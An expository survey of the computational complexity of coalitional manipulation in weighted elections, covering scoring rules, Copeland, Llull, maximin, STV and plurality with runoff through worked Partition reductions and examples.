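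### How the proof handles more candidates

With more than three candidates, the coalition could avoid choosing between a and b by giving its spare points to a harmless candidate or by putting both a and b in places worth 0 points. Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra prevent this by adding padding candidates, called c and d. The c candidates fill all but one of the places worth 0 points. The d candidates fill all the places worth more than 0 points except the first and last of them. This leaves a and b one place with points and one without on each coalition ballot.

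Take 2-approval with five candidates, p, a, b, c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>. The vector is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), so three places are worth nothing and the two c candidates have to occupy two of them. For K = 3, the fixed votes are:

- a > b > p > c<sub>1</sub> > c<sub>2</sub>, with weight 5
- b > a > p > c<sub>1</sub> > c<sub>2</sub>, with weight 5
- c<sub>1</sub> > c<sub>2</sub> > a > b > p, with weight 11
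- c<sub>2</sub> > c<sub>1</sub> > a > b > p, with weight 11

These votes give 10 points each to a and b, 22 each to c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>, and none to p. The coalition's weights are 4, 8 and 12, so p gets 24 points if every member approves p. Each member must also approve a second candidate. Approval from even the lightest member would raise c<sub>1</sub> or c<sub>2</sub> to 26, ahead of p, so the second approvals must all go to a or b. If a and b each get 12 more points, all four rivals finish with 22 and p wins. A coalition with weights 4, 4 and 16 fails because the member of weight 16 raises a or b to 26.

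The d candidates are needed when several places below first earn points. Under Borda with four candidates, p, a, b and d, the coalition's ballots should be p > d > a > b or p > d > b > a. Giving second place to d leaves the one-point and zero-point places for a and b. For K = 3, the construction uses fixed ballots a > d > b > p and b > d > a > p with weight 29 each, and a coalition with weights 8, 16 and 24. But d then beats p, because d gets 116 points from the fixed ballots and 96 from the coalition, for a total of 212, while p gets only 144.

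Three more fixed ballots, each with weight 117, solve this problem: a > b > p > d, b > p > a > d and p > a > b > d. Because a, b and p each place first, second and third once, each gains 702 points, and d gains none. Now p finishes with 846 and d with 212. If the coalition splits its weight equally, a and b finish with 842 each and p wins. With weights 8, 8 and 32, a or b reaches at least 850 and p loses.

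The same rotation works for any number of d candidates. For a fixed m, it takes a fixed number of extra ballots, and their weights have only slightly more digits than the numbers in the Partition instance, so the translation takes polynomial time. Vectors with exactly two zeros, such as 2-approval with four candidates, need different fixed ballots because the standard construction rotates the c candidates through places on one another's ballots, and here there is only one c candidate.

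The dichotomy also covers rules such as Borda that have a scoring vector for every number of candidates. If all these vectors meet the easiness condition, the problem stays in P when the number of candidates is unlimited. If any vector fails it, the problem is NP-complete, because elections with that number of candidates are already hard.

### The effect of dividing ballots

The coalition with weights 6, 6 and 24 fails under Borda only because its heaviest member cannot split its weight between two ballots. If that member could cast 6 units of weight as p > a > b and 18 as p > b > a, and the other two voted p > a > b, a and b would each get 18 points from the coalition's second-place votes and p would win.

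Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia (2010), in *A Scheduling Approach to Coalitional Manipulation*, proved that constructive manipulation is in P for every positional scoring rule if the coalition's members can divide their ballots in any proportions. They translate the problem into one of scheduling jobs on machines of different speeds. Each rival of p is a job whose size is the rival's lead over p in the fixed votes, and each place below first is a machine. A ballot of weight w with p first and a rival in place i reduces that rival's lead by (α<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>i</sub>)w. This corresponds to running machine i on the rival's job for w units of time, so lower places are faster machines.

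In the Borda example, a and b each lead p by 51 points, and the coalition has total weight 36. When the coalition ranks p first, second place reduces a candidate's lead by 1 per unit of weight and third place reduces it by 2. If coalition members with total weight 18 rank a second and b third, and the rest do the reverse, each lead falls by 18 + 36 = 54, so p finishes 3 points ahead of both.

Fast algorithms exist for this kind of scheduling when jobs can switch machines at any time. With whole ballots, a and b can switch places only between one ballot and the next. The coalition with weights 6, 12 and 18 can order its ballots so that one ends after 18 units. With weights 6, 6 and 24, this is impossible because the ballot of weight 24 spans that point in any order.

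### Equal weights and many candidates

By the earlier counting argument, manipulation with equal weights can be hard only when the number of candidates is unbounded. In that setting, the division between easy and hard scoring rules differs from the one for weighted votes.

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved that unweighted constructive manipulation is in P whenever the scoring vectors contain at most a fixed number of different values. Veto and k-approval use only the values 0 and 1, so both are easy to manipulate without weights for any number of candidates, and their hardness in weighted elections comes entirely from the weights. The number of values in the Borda vector grows with the number of candidates, and Conitzer and Walsh report that unweighted Borda manipulation is NP-complete even with two manipulators. A single manipulator can use the greedy procedure described earlier.

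Even the easy unweighted cases can require some care. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor give an example in which a candidate loses 3 points for being last on a ballot, 2 for being second to last, and none for any other place. Three rivals lead p by 4, 3 and 3 points, and two manipulators want p to at least tie. The only solution is to put the strongest rival second to last on both ballots and each of the other two last once, so a method that begins by putting the strongest rival last fails. Their general algorithm avoids such mistakes by working out how often each rival should occupy each place before assembling the ballots. They conjecture that the unweighted problem has no clean dichotomy, and that for some scoring rules its difficulty lies strictly between P and NP-complete.

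### Why stopping a candidate is easy

For destructive manipulation, a single theorem covers all positional scoring rules and several others. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is in P for any rule that meets three conditions:

- Each candidate gets a numerical score from the ballots, and the highest score wins.
- The winner can be computed in polynomial time.
- The scores are *monotone*: if a voter changes a ballot and every candidate who was below x is still below x, then x's score does not fall.

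For each rival x of h, the algorithm has every coalition member cast the same ballot, with x first, h last and the others in any order, and then works out who wins. The coalition can stop h if and only if h loses at least one of these m − 1 elections.

To see why, suppose the coalition can stop h with some set of possibly different ballots. Then some rival x has a higher score than h. Now replace every coalition ballot with one that ranks x first and h last. Every candidate who was below x still is, so x's score has not fallen. Every candidate who was above h still is, so h's score has not risen. Therefore x is still ahead of h, and the algorithm will find this when it tries x.

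Some third candidate may now be ahead of x, but h still loses. This proof also avoids the problem with ties described in the previous section, because it compares x only with h and does not require x to be the only winner. In the unique-winner model, the algorithm checks whether x's score is at least as high as h's.

Positional scoring rules make the test even simpler. If W is the coalition's total weight and F again denotes scores from the fixed votes, x finishes with F(x) + α<sub>1</sub>W and h with F(h) + α<sub>m</sub>W. The coalition can therefore stop h exactly when

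(α<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>m</sub>)W > F(h) − F(x)

for the rival x with the highest fixed score. Only that rival needs testing, since the coalition can give the same number of points to any of them.

Suppose the only fixed vote under Borda is h > a > b with weight 20. Then h has 40 points, a has 20 and b has none. If a coalition of total weight W votes a > b > h, a finishes with 20 + 2W points and h stays at 40. So a beats h exactly when 20 + 2W is more than 40, which requires a total weight of at least 11. Any coalition of total weight 12 therefore stops h by 44 points to 40, whether its weights are 2, 4 and 6 or 2, 2 and 8, or it consists of one voter of weight 12 or twelve voters of weight 1. A total weight of 10 produces a tie at 40, which is enough only in the unique-winner model.

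In the earlier Borda election, where the fixed votes give a and b 51 points each and p none, both coalitions of total weight 36 can prevent a from winning. If they put b first and a last on every ballot, b beats a by 123 points to 51. They can prevent b from winning in the same way. But only the coalition with weights 6, 12 and 18 can elect p, because the coalition must keep both a and b below p, and every ballot that puts p first gives points to one of them by putting it second. Whether destructive manipulation succeeds depends only on the coalition's total weight, while constructive manipulation also depends on how that weight is divided among its members.

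The theorem also applies beyond positional scoring, most notably to Copeland and maximin. A similar difference between the two goals appears in a rule based on the judging of ballroom dancing finals, studied in *Skating System Unveiled* (Horn, Nüsken and colleagues, 2025). The judges rank the couples, and the rule counts how many judges place each couple first, then first or second, and so on, until at least one couple has a majority. If more than one does, the couple with the highest count wins, with ties broken by the lowest sum of the counted places. In an example with five judges, a couple placed second by three of them beats a couple placed first by two and last by the other three.

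Horn and colleagues studied the weighted version of this rule in the unique-winner model. They showed that constructive manipulation is NP-complete with only four candidates, again by a reduction from Partition, and that destructive manipulation is in P. Both proofs adapt earlier work on Bucklin voting, an older rule that uses the same majority test but does not break ties by the sum of places.

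## Copeland and maximin

Copeland and maximin compare candidates two at a time, whereas positional scoring rules depend only on the places candidates occupy on each ballot. For any two candidates x and y, let N(x, y) be the total weight of the ballots that rank x above y. The *pairwise margin* of x over y is N(x, y) − N(y, x). If the margin is positive, x beats y, and if it is zero, they tie.

- Under *Copeland*, a candidate gets 1 point for each rival it beats, α points for each rival it ties with, and nothing for a defeat. The value α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The candidate with the most points wins.
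- Under *maximin*, a candidate's score is the smallest of its totals N(x, y) over all rivals y, in other words its support in its worst contest. The highest score wins.

The usual form of Copeland has α = 1/2. Conitzer and his co-authors instead subtract defeats from wins, which ranks the candidates in the same order. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Constructive Control*, explain that α = 1 gives the rule of the thirteenth-century thinker Ramon Llull. Some papers use the name Copeland for α = 0. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2008), in *Copeland Voting*, could not find a copy of Copeland's original manuscript, so they could not be certain which value Copeland intended.

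Suppose the votes are p > a > b with weight 3, a > b > p with weight 7 and b > p > a with weight 5. Then p beats a by 8 to 7, a beats b by 10 to 5, and b beats p by 12 to 3. Under Copeland, each candidate wins once and loses once, so all three tie. Under maximin, a wins with a score of 7, while b scores 5 and p scores 3.

If one candidate beats all the others, both rules elect that candidate. Under Copeland, every other candidate loses at least one contest and therefore has fewer points. Under maximin, the winner has more than half the weight in every contest, and each rival has less than half in at least one.

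### Stopping a candidate

Both scores are monotone as defined in the previous section. If votes change but every candidate who was below x stays below x, no total N(x, y) can fall. The maximin score of x is the smallest of these totals, so it cannot fall either. Under Copeland, the result of each of x's contests stays the same or improves, and since α lies between 0 and 1, x never loses points. The theorem on monotone scores therefore applies, and destructive manipulation is in P for both rules with any number of candidates, as Conitzer and colleagues concluded.

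For maximin, the test is as simple as for positional scoring. If the whole coalition ranks a rival x first and h last, x gains the coalition's total weight W in every contest and h gains nothing, so the coalition can stop h exactly when W exceeds h's lead over the strongest rival in the fixed votes. In the example above, a leads b by 7 to 5, so any coalition of total weight 3 or more can stop a by voting b > p > a.

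Under Copeland, the coalition has to test every rival, because the one with the most points in the fixed votes may not be the best one to support. A rival with several narrow defeats can gain more from the coalition's support than one with a single heavy defeat.

The constructive problem depends on the number of candidates, the value of a tie and the winner model:

| Candidates | Winner model | Copeland, α = 0 | Copeland, 0 < α < 1 | Llull, α = 1 | Maximin |
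|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Unique | NP-complete | P | P | P |
| 3 | Nonunique | NP-complete | NP-complete | P | P |
| 4 | Either | NP-complete | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| 5 or any larger fixed number | Either | NP-complete | NP-complete | Open | NP-complete |

### Three candidates under maximin

Under either rule, a coalition that wants p to win can put p first on every ballot, since this helps p in its own contests and doesn't affect the contests between its rivals. With three candidates, each member then chooses between p > a > b and p > b > a. This choice was enough to make the problem NP-complete under Borda. Under maximin, if any combination of these ballots elects p, the coalition can also elect p by having every member cast the same ballot.

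Conitzer and colleagues prove this by looking at a successful set of ballots and asking where a and b do worst.

1. Suppose a does worse against b than against p, and b does worse against a than against p. One of them, say a, has at least half the total weight in the contest between the two, so a's score is at least half. But a does even better against p, which leaves p with less than half. Then p does not win, so this case cannot occur.
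2. Otherwise one of them, say a, does at least as badly against p as against b. Then a's score is N(a, p), which the order of a and b on the coalition's ballots does not affect. If every member now votes p > a > b, the scores of a and p stay the same and b's score can only fall, so p still wins.

The coalition therefore only has to try two ballots, and the argument holds in both winner models.

In the earlier example, p starts last with a score of 3. If a coalition of total weight 6 votes p > a > b, p rises to 9 while a stays at 7 and b at 5, so p wins even though b still beats p by 12 to 9. If the coalition votes p > b > a instead, b rises to 11 and wins. The coalition has to choose the right ballot, but how its weight is divided among its members makes no difference.

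### Three candidates under Copeland

The usual Copeland rule has the same property in the unique-winner model, and the reasoning applies to every α above 0. Once all members rank p first, the results of p's two contests are fixed.

- If p beats both rivals, p wins alone.
- If p loses to a rival, p has at most 1 point and that rival has at least 1, so p cannot win alone.
- If p ties with both, p has 2α points. Whichever rival does better in the contest between a and b has at least as many, so again p cannot win alone.
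- If p beats a and ties with b, p has 1 + α points. Now b is the danger, since b already has α points from the tie and would catch p by beating a. Every member should therefore vote p > a > b. Even if a beats b, a has only 1 point, which is less than 1 + α.

The last step fails if α = 0, because then p has only 1 point and a or b can catch p by beating the other. The coalition therefore has to make a and b tie exactly. Faliszewski and colleagues used this requirement in a reduction from Partition. With K = 3, the fixed votes are a > p > b and b > a > p, with weight 3 each. A coalition of weights 1, 2 and 3 that puts p first ties p with a at 6 to 6 and makes p beat b by 9 to 3. It can then split its weight equally between a and b in second place, so that they tie at 6 to 6 and p wins alone with 1 point. A coalition of weights 1, 1 and 4 cannot split equally, so either a or b beats the other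 and ties with p for first place.

Even a small reward for ties removes the difficulty. If α = 0.1, either coalition can vote p > b > a with its whole weight. Then p has 1.1 points, b has 1 and a has 0.1.

In the nonunique-winner model, the constructive problem is NP-complete for every α below 1. In the earlier example, with fixed votes a > b > p and b > a > p of weight 3 each, a coalition of weight 6 can at best make p tie with both a and b, which gives p 2α points. Unless a and b also tie with each other, one of them gets 1 + α points, which is more than 2α when α < 1. So for p to win, the coalition must again split its weight equally between votes that rank a above b and votes that rank b above a.

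For Llull's rule, 1 + α and 2α are both 2, so p is among the winners however the coalition orders a and b. The general method for this case starts with every member ranking p first. The coalition succeeds if p then has 2 points and fails if p has none. If p has 1 point, one rival, say a, has beaten p, so the coalition votes p > b > a, the ballot most likely to make a lose to b, and checks whether p is a winner.

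### Four candidates under Copeland

A fourth candidate makes the unique-winner problem hard for the usual Copeland rule as well. In a reduction, one can choose the margins first and then construct votes that produce them. To give x a lead over y, one adds two ballots of equal weight w. The first ranks x first, y second and the others below them. The second ranks the others first in reverse order, then x, then y. Together they add 2w to x's margin over y and leave all other margins unchanged. With enough such pairs, one can produce any set of even margins.

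Conitzer and colleagues use more compact votes. For a Partition instance with total 2K, the fixed ballots have weights 2K + 2, 2K + 2, K + 1 and K + 1, and the coalition's weights are the numbers themselves. With K = 3, the fixed votes are:

- p > a > b > c, with weight 8
- c > p > b > a, with weight 8
- a > b > c > p, with weight 4
- b > a > c > p, with weight 4

In these votes, p beats a and b, a and b both beat c, and c beats p, each time by 16 to 8. The coalition has a total weight of 6, so it cannot overturn a margin of 8. It can change only the result between a and b, who are tied at 12. With α = 1/2, the two test coalitions can achieve the following.

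| Coalition | Most even result for a against b | p | a | b | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 15 to 15 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | p wins alone |
| 1, 1, 4 | 16 to 14 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | p and a tie |

The position of p on the coalition's ballots makes no difference here. To make p the only winner, the coalition has to solve a Partition problem about two other candidates.

The same votes work for every α below 1, because if a and b tie, they have 1 + α points each, which is less than p's 2. They do not work in the nonunique-winner model, where p is a winner whatever the coalition does. Conitzer and his co-authors acknowledge that this is their only proof that depends on how they treat ties. In the nonunique-winner model, the problem is already NP-complete with three candidates. It remains so with a fourth candidate d, because one can add heavy fixed ballots a > b > p > d and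 p > b > a > d of equal weight, which cancel out among a, b and p and put d too far behind to affect the result.

### Four candidates under maximin

The maximin reduction, which Conitzer and Sandholm already had in 2002, does not rely on ties. It arranges the three rivals in a cycle, so that every coalition ballot has to help at least one of them in its worst contest. The fixed ballots have weights 7K − 1, 7K − 1, 4K − 1 and 5K, and the coalition's weights are twice the numbers in the Partition instance. With K = 3, the fixed votes are:

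- a > b > c > p, with weight 20
- b > c > a > p, with weight 20
- c > a > b > p, with weight 11
- p > c > a > b, with weight 15

Candidate a does worst against c, with a weight of 20. Candidate b does worst against a, also with 20, and c does worst against b, with 26. Candidate p has 15 against each rival. A coalition of total weight 12 that ranks p first raises p to 27, so each rival has to stay at 26 or below for p to win.

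1. No coalition member can rank c above b, since even a weight of 2 would take c to 28.
2. Members who rank a above c can have a total weight of at most 6, because a may rise only from 20 to 26.
3. Members who rank b above a can also have a total weight of at most 6, for the same reason.
4. Every member does at least one of these two things. A member who does not rank a above c has b above c and c above a, and so has b above a.
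5. The total weight is 12, so the two groups must weigh exactly 6 each.

With weights 2, 4 and 6, the first two members can vote p > a > b > c and the third p > b > c > a. Then a, b and c all score 26 and p wins with 27. With weights 2, 2 and 8, the heaviest member adds 8 to a or b, which raises that rival's score to at least 28. Because all the coalition's weights are even, no rival can score exactly 27, so the proof holds in both winner models.

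Both coalitions can still stop the leader c. If they rank a first and c last on every ballot, a's score rises to 32 while c's stays at 26.

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) derives a sufficient condition for coalitional manipulation to be impossible in a maximin election. Suppose x wins when everyone votes sincerely, and all the voters who prefer d to x form a coalition to elect d. Only these voters rank d above x, so d's final score cannot exceed their total weight. To lower x's score to that level, they must reduce x's support against some candidate e. But they cannot change the ballots of outsiders who rank x above both d and e. If the weight of those outsiders is greater than the coalition's weight for every choice of d and e, no such coalition can succeed.

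This can happen even when x has few first places. If the sincere votes are x > d > e with weight 4, d > x > e with weight 3 and e > x > d with weight 3, voters with only four-tenths of the total weight rank x first. Yet the voters who prefer d to x have a weight of only 3, as do those who prefer e to x, while those who rank x above both have a weight of 4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for x to be safe.

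### Why four-candidate Llull is easy

The hardness in the Copeland reductions comes from exact ties. Under Llull's rule, a tie is worth as much as a win. *Manipulation Complexity of Same-System Runoff Elections* (Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2014) points out that a tie therefore never helps p more than a decisive result does. If the four-candidate Copeland election above were scored under Llull's rule, a tie between a and b would give them 2 points each, level with p, and a decisive result would also give the winner 2.

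Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2012), in *Weighted Manipulation for Four-Candidate Llull Is Easy*, proved that the constructive problem is in P in both winner models. Once every coalition member ranks p first, p's score and the points each rival takes from p are fixed, so only the three contests among the rivals a, b and c remain. A tie earns a full point, so a rival misses a point only by losing outright. The coalition therefore needs a set of outright defeats that keeps every rival's score low enough for p to win.

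If some ranking agrees with all these defeats, every member can cast it, and no other ballots would make the defeats more likely. The coalition can check whether this works by trying its whole weight on each of the six ballots that put p first. If no ranking agrees with them, each of the three rivals has to lose once, so they beat one another in a cycle. This happens in the unique-winner model when p ties with all three, and in the nonunique-winner model when p ties with two and loses to the third.

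Identical ballots are not always enough in this situation. Suppose the fixed votes are a > b > c > p and c > b > a > p, with weight 3 each, and the coalition has three members of weight 2. The three rivals tie one another on the fixed votes, and p ties each of them once the whole coalition ranks p first, so p has 3 points. If the members cast identical ballots, their second choice beats the other two rivals and also reaches 3. If they instead vote p > a > b > c, p > b > c > a and p > c > a > b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 7 to 5, and p wins alone with 3 points to 2 for each rival.

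Neither test coalition can do this, although both also have a total weight of 6. Every ballot contradicts at least one of the three results in a cycle, so the members fall into three groups according to the result their ballots contradict. Here each group must weigh less than 3, but each test coalition has a member of weight 3 or 4. Splitting into two groups of equal weight, which helps the 1-2-3 coalition elsewhere, does not help here.

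Dividing weights into three groups sounds as hard as Partition, but these groups have room to spare. Let W be the coalition's weight, and let D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub> and D<sub>3</sub> be the margins by which the fixed votes favour the three results of the cycle, with a negative number where they favour the opposite result. The group that contradicts result i must weigh less than

(W + D<sub>i</sub>)/2.

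The cycle can run in either direction. Reversing it changes the sign of every D<sub>i</sub>, so in at least one direction the three margins sum to zero or more. The limits then sum to at least 3W/2, while the members to be placed have a total weight of only W.

If all three limits are positive, a member lighter than W/4 always fits in some group. It would fail to fit only if the space left in every group were no more than its weight, and the total space left is too large for that. At most four members weigh W/4 or more, and the coalition can try all 81 ways of placing them.

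If the heavy members do not fit in this direction, the opposite cycle may still work, and a check of the possible cases shows that it needs no exact split either. If a coalition has five or more members and all three margins are smaller than W in size, it can produce a cycle unless its heaviest member weighs at least (W + D)/2, where D is the size of the largest margin. A member that heavy can prevent any of the three contests from going against its own ranking. Coalitions of up to four members can try every combination of ballots. A margin of W or more rules out one direction of the cycle, which makes the check easier still.

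The result is specific to a single round of Llull: a runoff among tied winners makes even the four-candidate problem NP-complete.

### Five or more candidates

For maximin, and for Copeland with α below 1, extra candidates do not make the constructive problem easier, since fixed votes can always put them too far behind to matter. For Llull's rule, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2015), in *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties*, list the weighted problem as open for every fixed number of candidates above four, and it appears to remain open. With four or more rivals, the necessary defeats can include several overlapping cycles, which the argument for a single cycle of three does not cover. The difficulty arises because ballots must be transitive. If voters could submit cyclic preferences, the problem would be in P for any number of candidates.

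With an unlimited number of candidates, Llull's rule is hard to manipulate in the nonunique-winner model, even without weights. For a single manipulator, the greedy procedure works under Copeland with any α. But Faliszewski and colleagues proved in 2008 that even two manipulators of weight 1 face an NP-complete problem for every rational α strictly between 0 and 1, except 1/2. Later work extended the result to α = 0 and α = 1. According to Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, hardness had still not been proved for the usual value, 1/2, in 2015.

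The proof for α below 1/2 starts from a different NP-complete problem, *Exact Cover by 3-Sets*. The problem is to decide, given 3k elements and n three-element sets, whether some k of the sets together contain every element exactly once. The election has a candidate for each element and one for each set. Two manipulators can turn a contest that one candidate was winning by 2 into a tie, so that candidate loses 1 − α points and the other gains α.

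Each set candidate starts with 3 − 3α points too many for p to win, so the manipulators have to turn at least three of its wins into ties. These ties can be with the three elements in the set, but each element candidate can accept only one such tie without overtaking p. They can also be with some auxiliary candidates, whose extra points are passed along a chain to a "counter" candidate who can accept only n − k such gains. At least k sets must therefore tie with all three of their elements. Since there are only 3k elements and each can accept one tie, exactly k sets do so, and they form an exact cover.

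## Single transferable vote and plurality with runoff

Unlike the rules in the last two sections, which count the ballots once, single transferable vote and plurality with runoff eliminate candidates in stages and recount the ballots among those who remain. Of the deterministic rules that Conitzer and colleagues compared, these are the only two for which destructive manipulation, or preventing a candidate from winning, is NP-complete. The problem is NP-complete for both even with only three candidates.

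- Under *single transferable vote* (STV), each ballot counts for the highest-ranked candidate still in the race. In every round the candidate with the least weight drops out, and that candidate's ballots transfer to the next remaining candidate on each. The last one left wins.
- Under *plurality with runoff*, all candidates except the two with the most first places drop out at once. Each ballot then counts for whichever of the two it ranks higher.

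STV can also fill several seats at once. The single-winner form, which is the one meant here, often goes by the name instant-runoff voting.

With three candidates, both rules drop the candidate with the fewest first places and then compare the other two head to head, so they always elect the same winner. With four they can differ. Suppose the votes are a > b > c > d with weight 7, b > c > a > d with weight 6, c > b > a > d with weight 5 and d > c > b > a with weight 3. Plurality with runoff sends a and b to the second round, where b wins by 14 to 7. Under STV, only d drops out in the first round, and its votes transfer to c, which then has 8. This leaves b last with 6, so b drops out next and c beats a by 14 to 7.

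### Stopping a candidate

The destructive reduction starts, as usual, from a Partition instance with total 2K. Conitzer and colleagues give the coalition members twice the weights in the instance and use three fixed ballots, with weights 6K, 6K and 8K − 1. For K = 3, the fixed votes are:

- a > h > b, with weight 18
- b > h > a, with weight 18
- h > a > b, with weight 23

The coalition has a total weight of 12 and wants h to lose. If a or b drops out first, 18 units of fixed weight transfer to h, who then has at least 41 of the 71 in the final round and wins. The coalition therefore has to make h drop out in the first round by lifting both a and b above 23. Since the coalition's weights are all even, a and b each need at least 6 more, which together takes the coalition's entire weight.

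| Coalition | Most even split | a | b | h | Drops out first | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 6 and 6 | 24 | 24 | 23 | h | a beats b, 47 to 24 |
| 2, 2, 8 | 4 and 8 | 22 | 26 | 23 | a | h beats b, 41 to 30 |

Ties do not affect the proof, because h's total is always odd and a's and b's totals are always even. The two rules are identical when there are three candidates, so the same proof shows that the destructive problem is NP-complete for plurality with runoff. Both rules stay hard to manipulate with more candidates, because one can add dummy candidates who have no chance of winning.

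### Why the simple destructive test fails

For Borda, Copeland and maximin, a coalition that can stop h from winning can do so with identical ballots that put one rival first and h last. Here such ballots fail. If the whole 2-4-6 coalition votes a > b > h, a has 30 and h has 23, but b has only 18 and is eliminated. After b's votes transfer, h beats a by 41 to 30. Putting b first on every ballot fails in the same way. To push h into last place, the coalition has to help two rivals at once, but each ballot can rank only one of them first.

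The theorem behind the simple test requires a score that never falls when a candidate moves up on a ballot. Under STV, the number of rounds a candidate survives can fall when this happens, so it does not meet the requirement. In the first row of the table, a wins because h drops out and 23 units of weight transfer to a. If the member of weight 6 who voted b > a > h switches to a > b > h, which only moves a up, then b drops out instead of h, and a loses to h.

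Rules with this defect are called non-monotonic. Davies, Narodytska and Walsh (2012), in *Eliminating the Weakest Link*, describe the loss of monotonicity as a significant drawback of using elimination to make a rule more resistant to manipulation. The destructive test needs only a weaker condition, which Conitzer and colleagues call *weak monotonicity*: if the coalition can elect x at all, then ranking x first and y last on all its ballots must keep y from winning. The example violates even this condition, since the 2-4-6 coalition can elect a, but h still wins when it ranks a first and h last.

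In this election, h also beats each rival head to head by 41 to 30, even when the whole coalition ranks h last. Copeland and maximin would therefore elect h whatever the coalition did. STV can eliminate such a candidate early for having too few first-place votes, which gives the coalition a chance to stop h from winning.

### Electing a candidate

In the constructive reduction, which Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2002, the coalition has to support a candidate it does not want. The coalition's weights are again twice the numbers in the Partition instance, and the fixed ballots have weights 6K − 1, 4K and 4K. For K = 3, they are:

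- b > p > a, with weight 17
- a > b > p, with weight 12
- p > a > b, with weight 12

If the whole coalition puts p first, p leads the first round with 24, ahead of b with 17 and a with 12. But a then drops out, its ballots transfer to b, and b wins by 29 to 24. To win, p needs the 17 ballots that rank b first, and p receives them only if b drops out before a. So p and a must both score above 17 in the first round, and each needs at least 6 of the coalition's 12 to do so.

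With weights 2, 4 and 6, the member of weight 6 can vote a > p > b while the others vote p > a > b. Then p and a have 18 each, b drops out with 17, and p beats a by 35 to 18. With weights 2, 2 and 8, the most even split between a and p gives one of them 4 and the other 8. If a gets the 4, a drops out with 16 and b beats p by 29 to 24. If p gets the 4, p drops out. Again, b cannot tie with a or p, because b's total of 17 is odd and theirs are even.

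The 2-2-8 coalition can still prevent b from winning if all its members vote for a. So in a particular election, destructive manipulation can be possible when constructive manipulation is not, even though both problems are NP-complete in general.

### From four candidates to three

The 2002 paper proved that destructive manipulation of STV is hard with four candidates, and Conitzer and colleagues lowered the number to three in their 2003 follow-up. The older proof is still instructive because it embeds the constructive problem in the destructive one.

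It takes a three-candidate election with total weight W, such as the one just described with W = 53, and adds a fourth candidate h at the bottom of all the fixed ballots. New fixed ballots with total weight W + 5, here 58, rank h first. Six more ballots of weight 1 rank a, b and p first, two each. Their lower places are arranged so that whichever of these three candidates remain share the six ballots equally, as long as p is one of them.

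No candidate can overtake h before the final round, and the other ballots weigh 59 in total. A candidate needs all of them to beat h. Only p can get them all, because two of the six extra ballots rank p first and h second, and they transfer to h if p drops out. The coalition can therefore stop h only by getting p into the final, which is the original constructive problem. With weights 2, 4 and 6, b drops out first and a second, and p beats h by 59 to 58. With weights 2, 2 and 8, a drops out first and p second, and h beats b by 60 to 57.

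### The same rules without weights

Narodytska, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules*, note that STV is hard to manipulate with or without weights, while plurality with runoff is hard to manipulate only with weights.

In plurality with runoff, a coalition that wants p to win has to choose an opponent x for the second round, give x enough first places to reach it, and give the rest to p. First places for anyone else don't help, since switching them to p would keep p and x in the top two. If the n members all have weight 1, only the number who vote for x matters, so there are n + 1 possibilities for each of the m − 1 opponents. If the weights differ, the coalition has to find members whose combined weight is large enough to get x into the second round but small enough for p to win it.

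STV can have many rounds, and a ballot that prevents the right candidate's elimination in one round may prevent the wrong candidate's in another. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that manipulating STV is NP-complete even for a single manipulator. Their result depends on having both many candidates and many voters, since Coleman and Teague (2007), in *On The Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, give algorithms for the unweighted problem that are fast when either number is fixed. According to *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026), Coleman and Teague's method is still the best exact one for coalitions. Its running time is proportional to m! times the number of voters, where m is the number of candidates. For six candidates m! is 720, and for fifteen it is about 1.3 trillion.

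A separate question is how often a coalition can manipulate the election at all. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, reports that earlier studies using simulated and real ballots found instant-runoff voting and some of its variants more resistant to coalitions than the other classical rules.

### A runoff among tied winners

Plurality with runoff always has a second round, but Fitzsimmons and colleagues studied runoffs that take place only when candidates tie for first place. Only the tied candidates then face each other, under the same rule. North Carolina and many districts in California settle tied general elections this way, with plurality in both rounds and voters casting new ballots in the second.

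Weighted constructive manipulation of plurality stays in P when only tied winners advance to the runoff. Voting for p remains the best strategy in both rounds, because p can do no better than win outright. The top-two version is NP-complete because p may need a particular opponent in the final, and the coalition has to use some of its own votes to get that opponent there.

Manipulation under the other positional scoring rules was already NP-complete and remains so. In the reductions for these rules, either p can win the first round alone, so there is no runoff, or p cannot tie for first and so never reaches a runoff.

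Llull's rule with four candidates changes from P to NP-complete. With a runoff, it also matters who else advances, and the coalition may need a tie to get the right candidates through. For K = 3, suppose that in the fixed votes p beats a, a beats b, b beats c and c beats p, each by 8, while c beats a by 6 and p and b tie. A coalition of total weight 6 cannot overturn the margins of 8.

1. No candidate can get more than 2 points. Without a runoff, the coalition could simply rank p above b on every ballot, which gives p 2 points and a share of the victory.
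2. With a runoff, c is a problem. Whatever the coalition does, c has 2 points and goes through, and c beats p.
3. If p beats b, then b has only 1 point and stays behind, and c wins the runoff alone. If b beats p, then p stays behind. So p and b have to tie.
4. The coalition also has to rank a above c on every ballot, which makes those two tie and takes a through as well. Otherwise b would win the runoff against p and c.

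A coalition with weights 1, 2 and 3 can make p one of the winners. The members of weight 1 and 2 vote p > b > a > c, and the member of weight 3 votes b > p > a > c. All four candidates then have 2 points and advance to the second round, which ends in the same four-way tie. A coalition with weights 1, 1 and 4 fails because it cannot make p and b tie. As in the STV reduction, voters holding half the coalition's weight must rank someone other than p first. With only three candidates, adding a runoff does not change the complexity of manipulating Llull's rule, because p can win with a runoff exactly when p can be among the winners of the first round.

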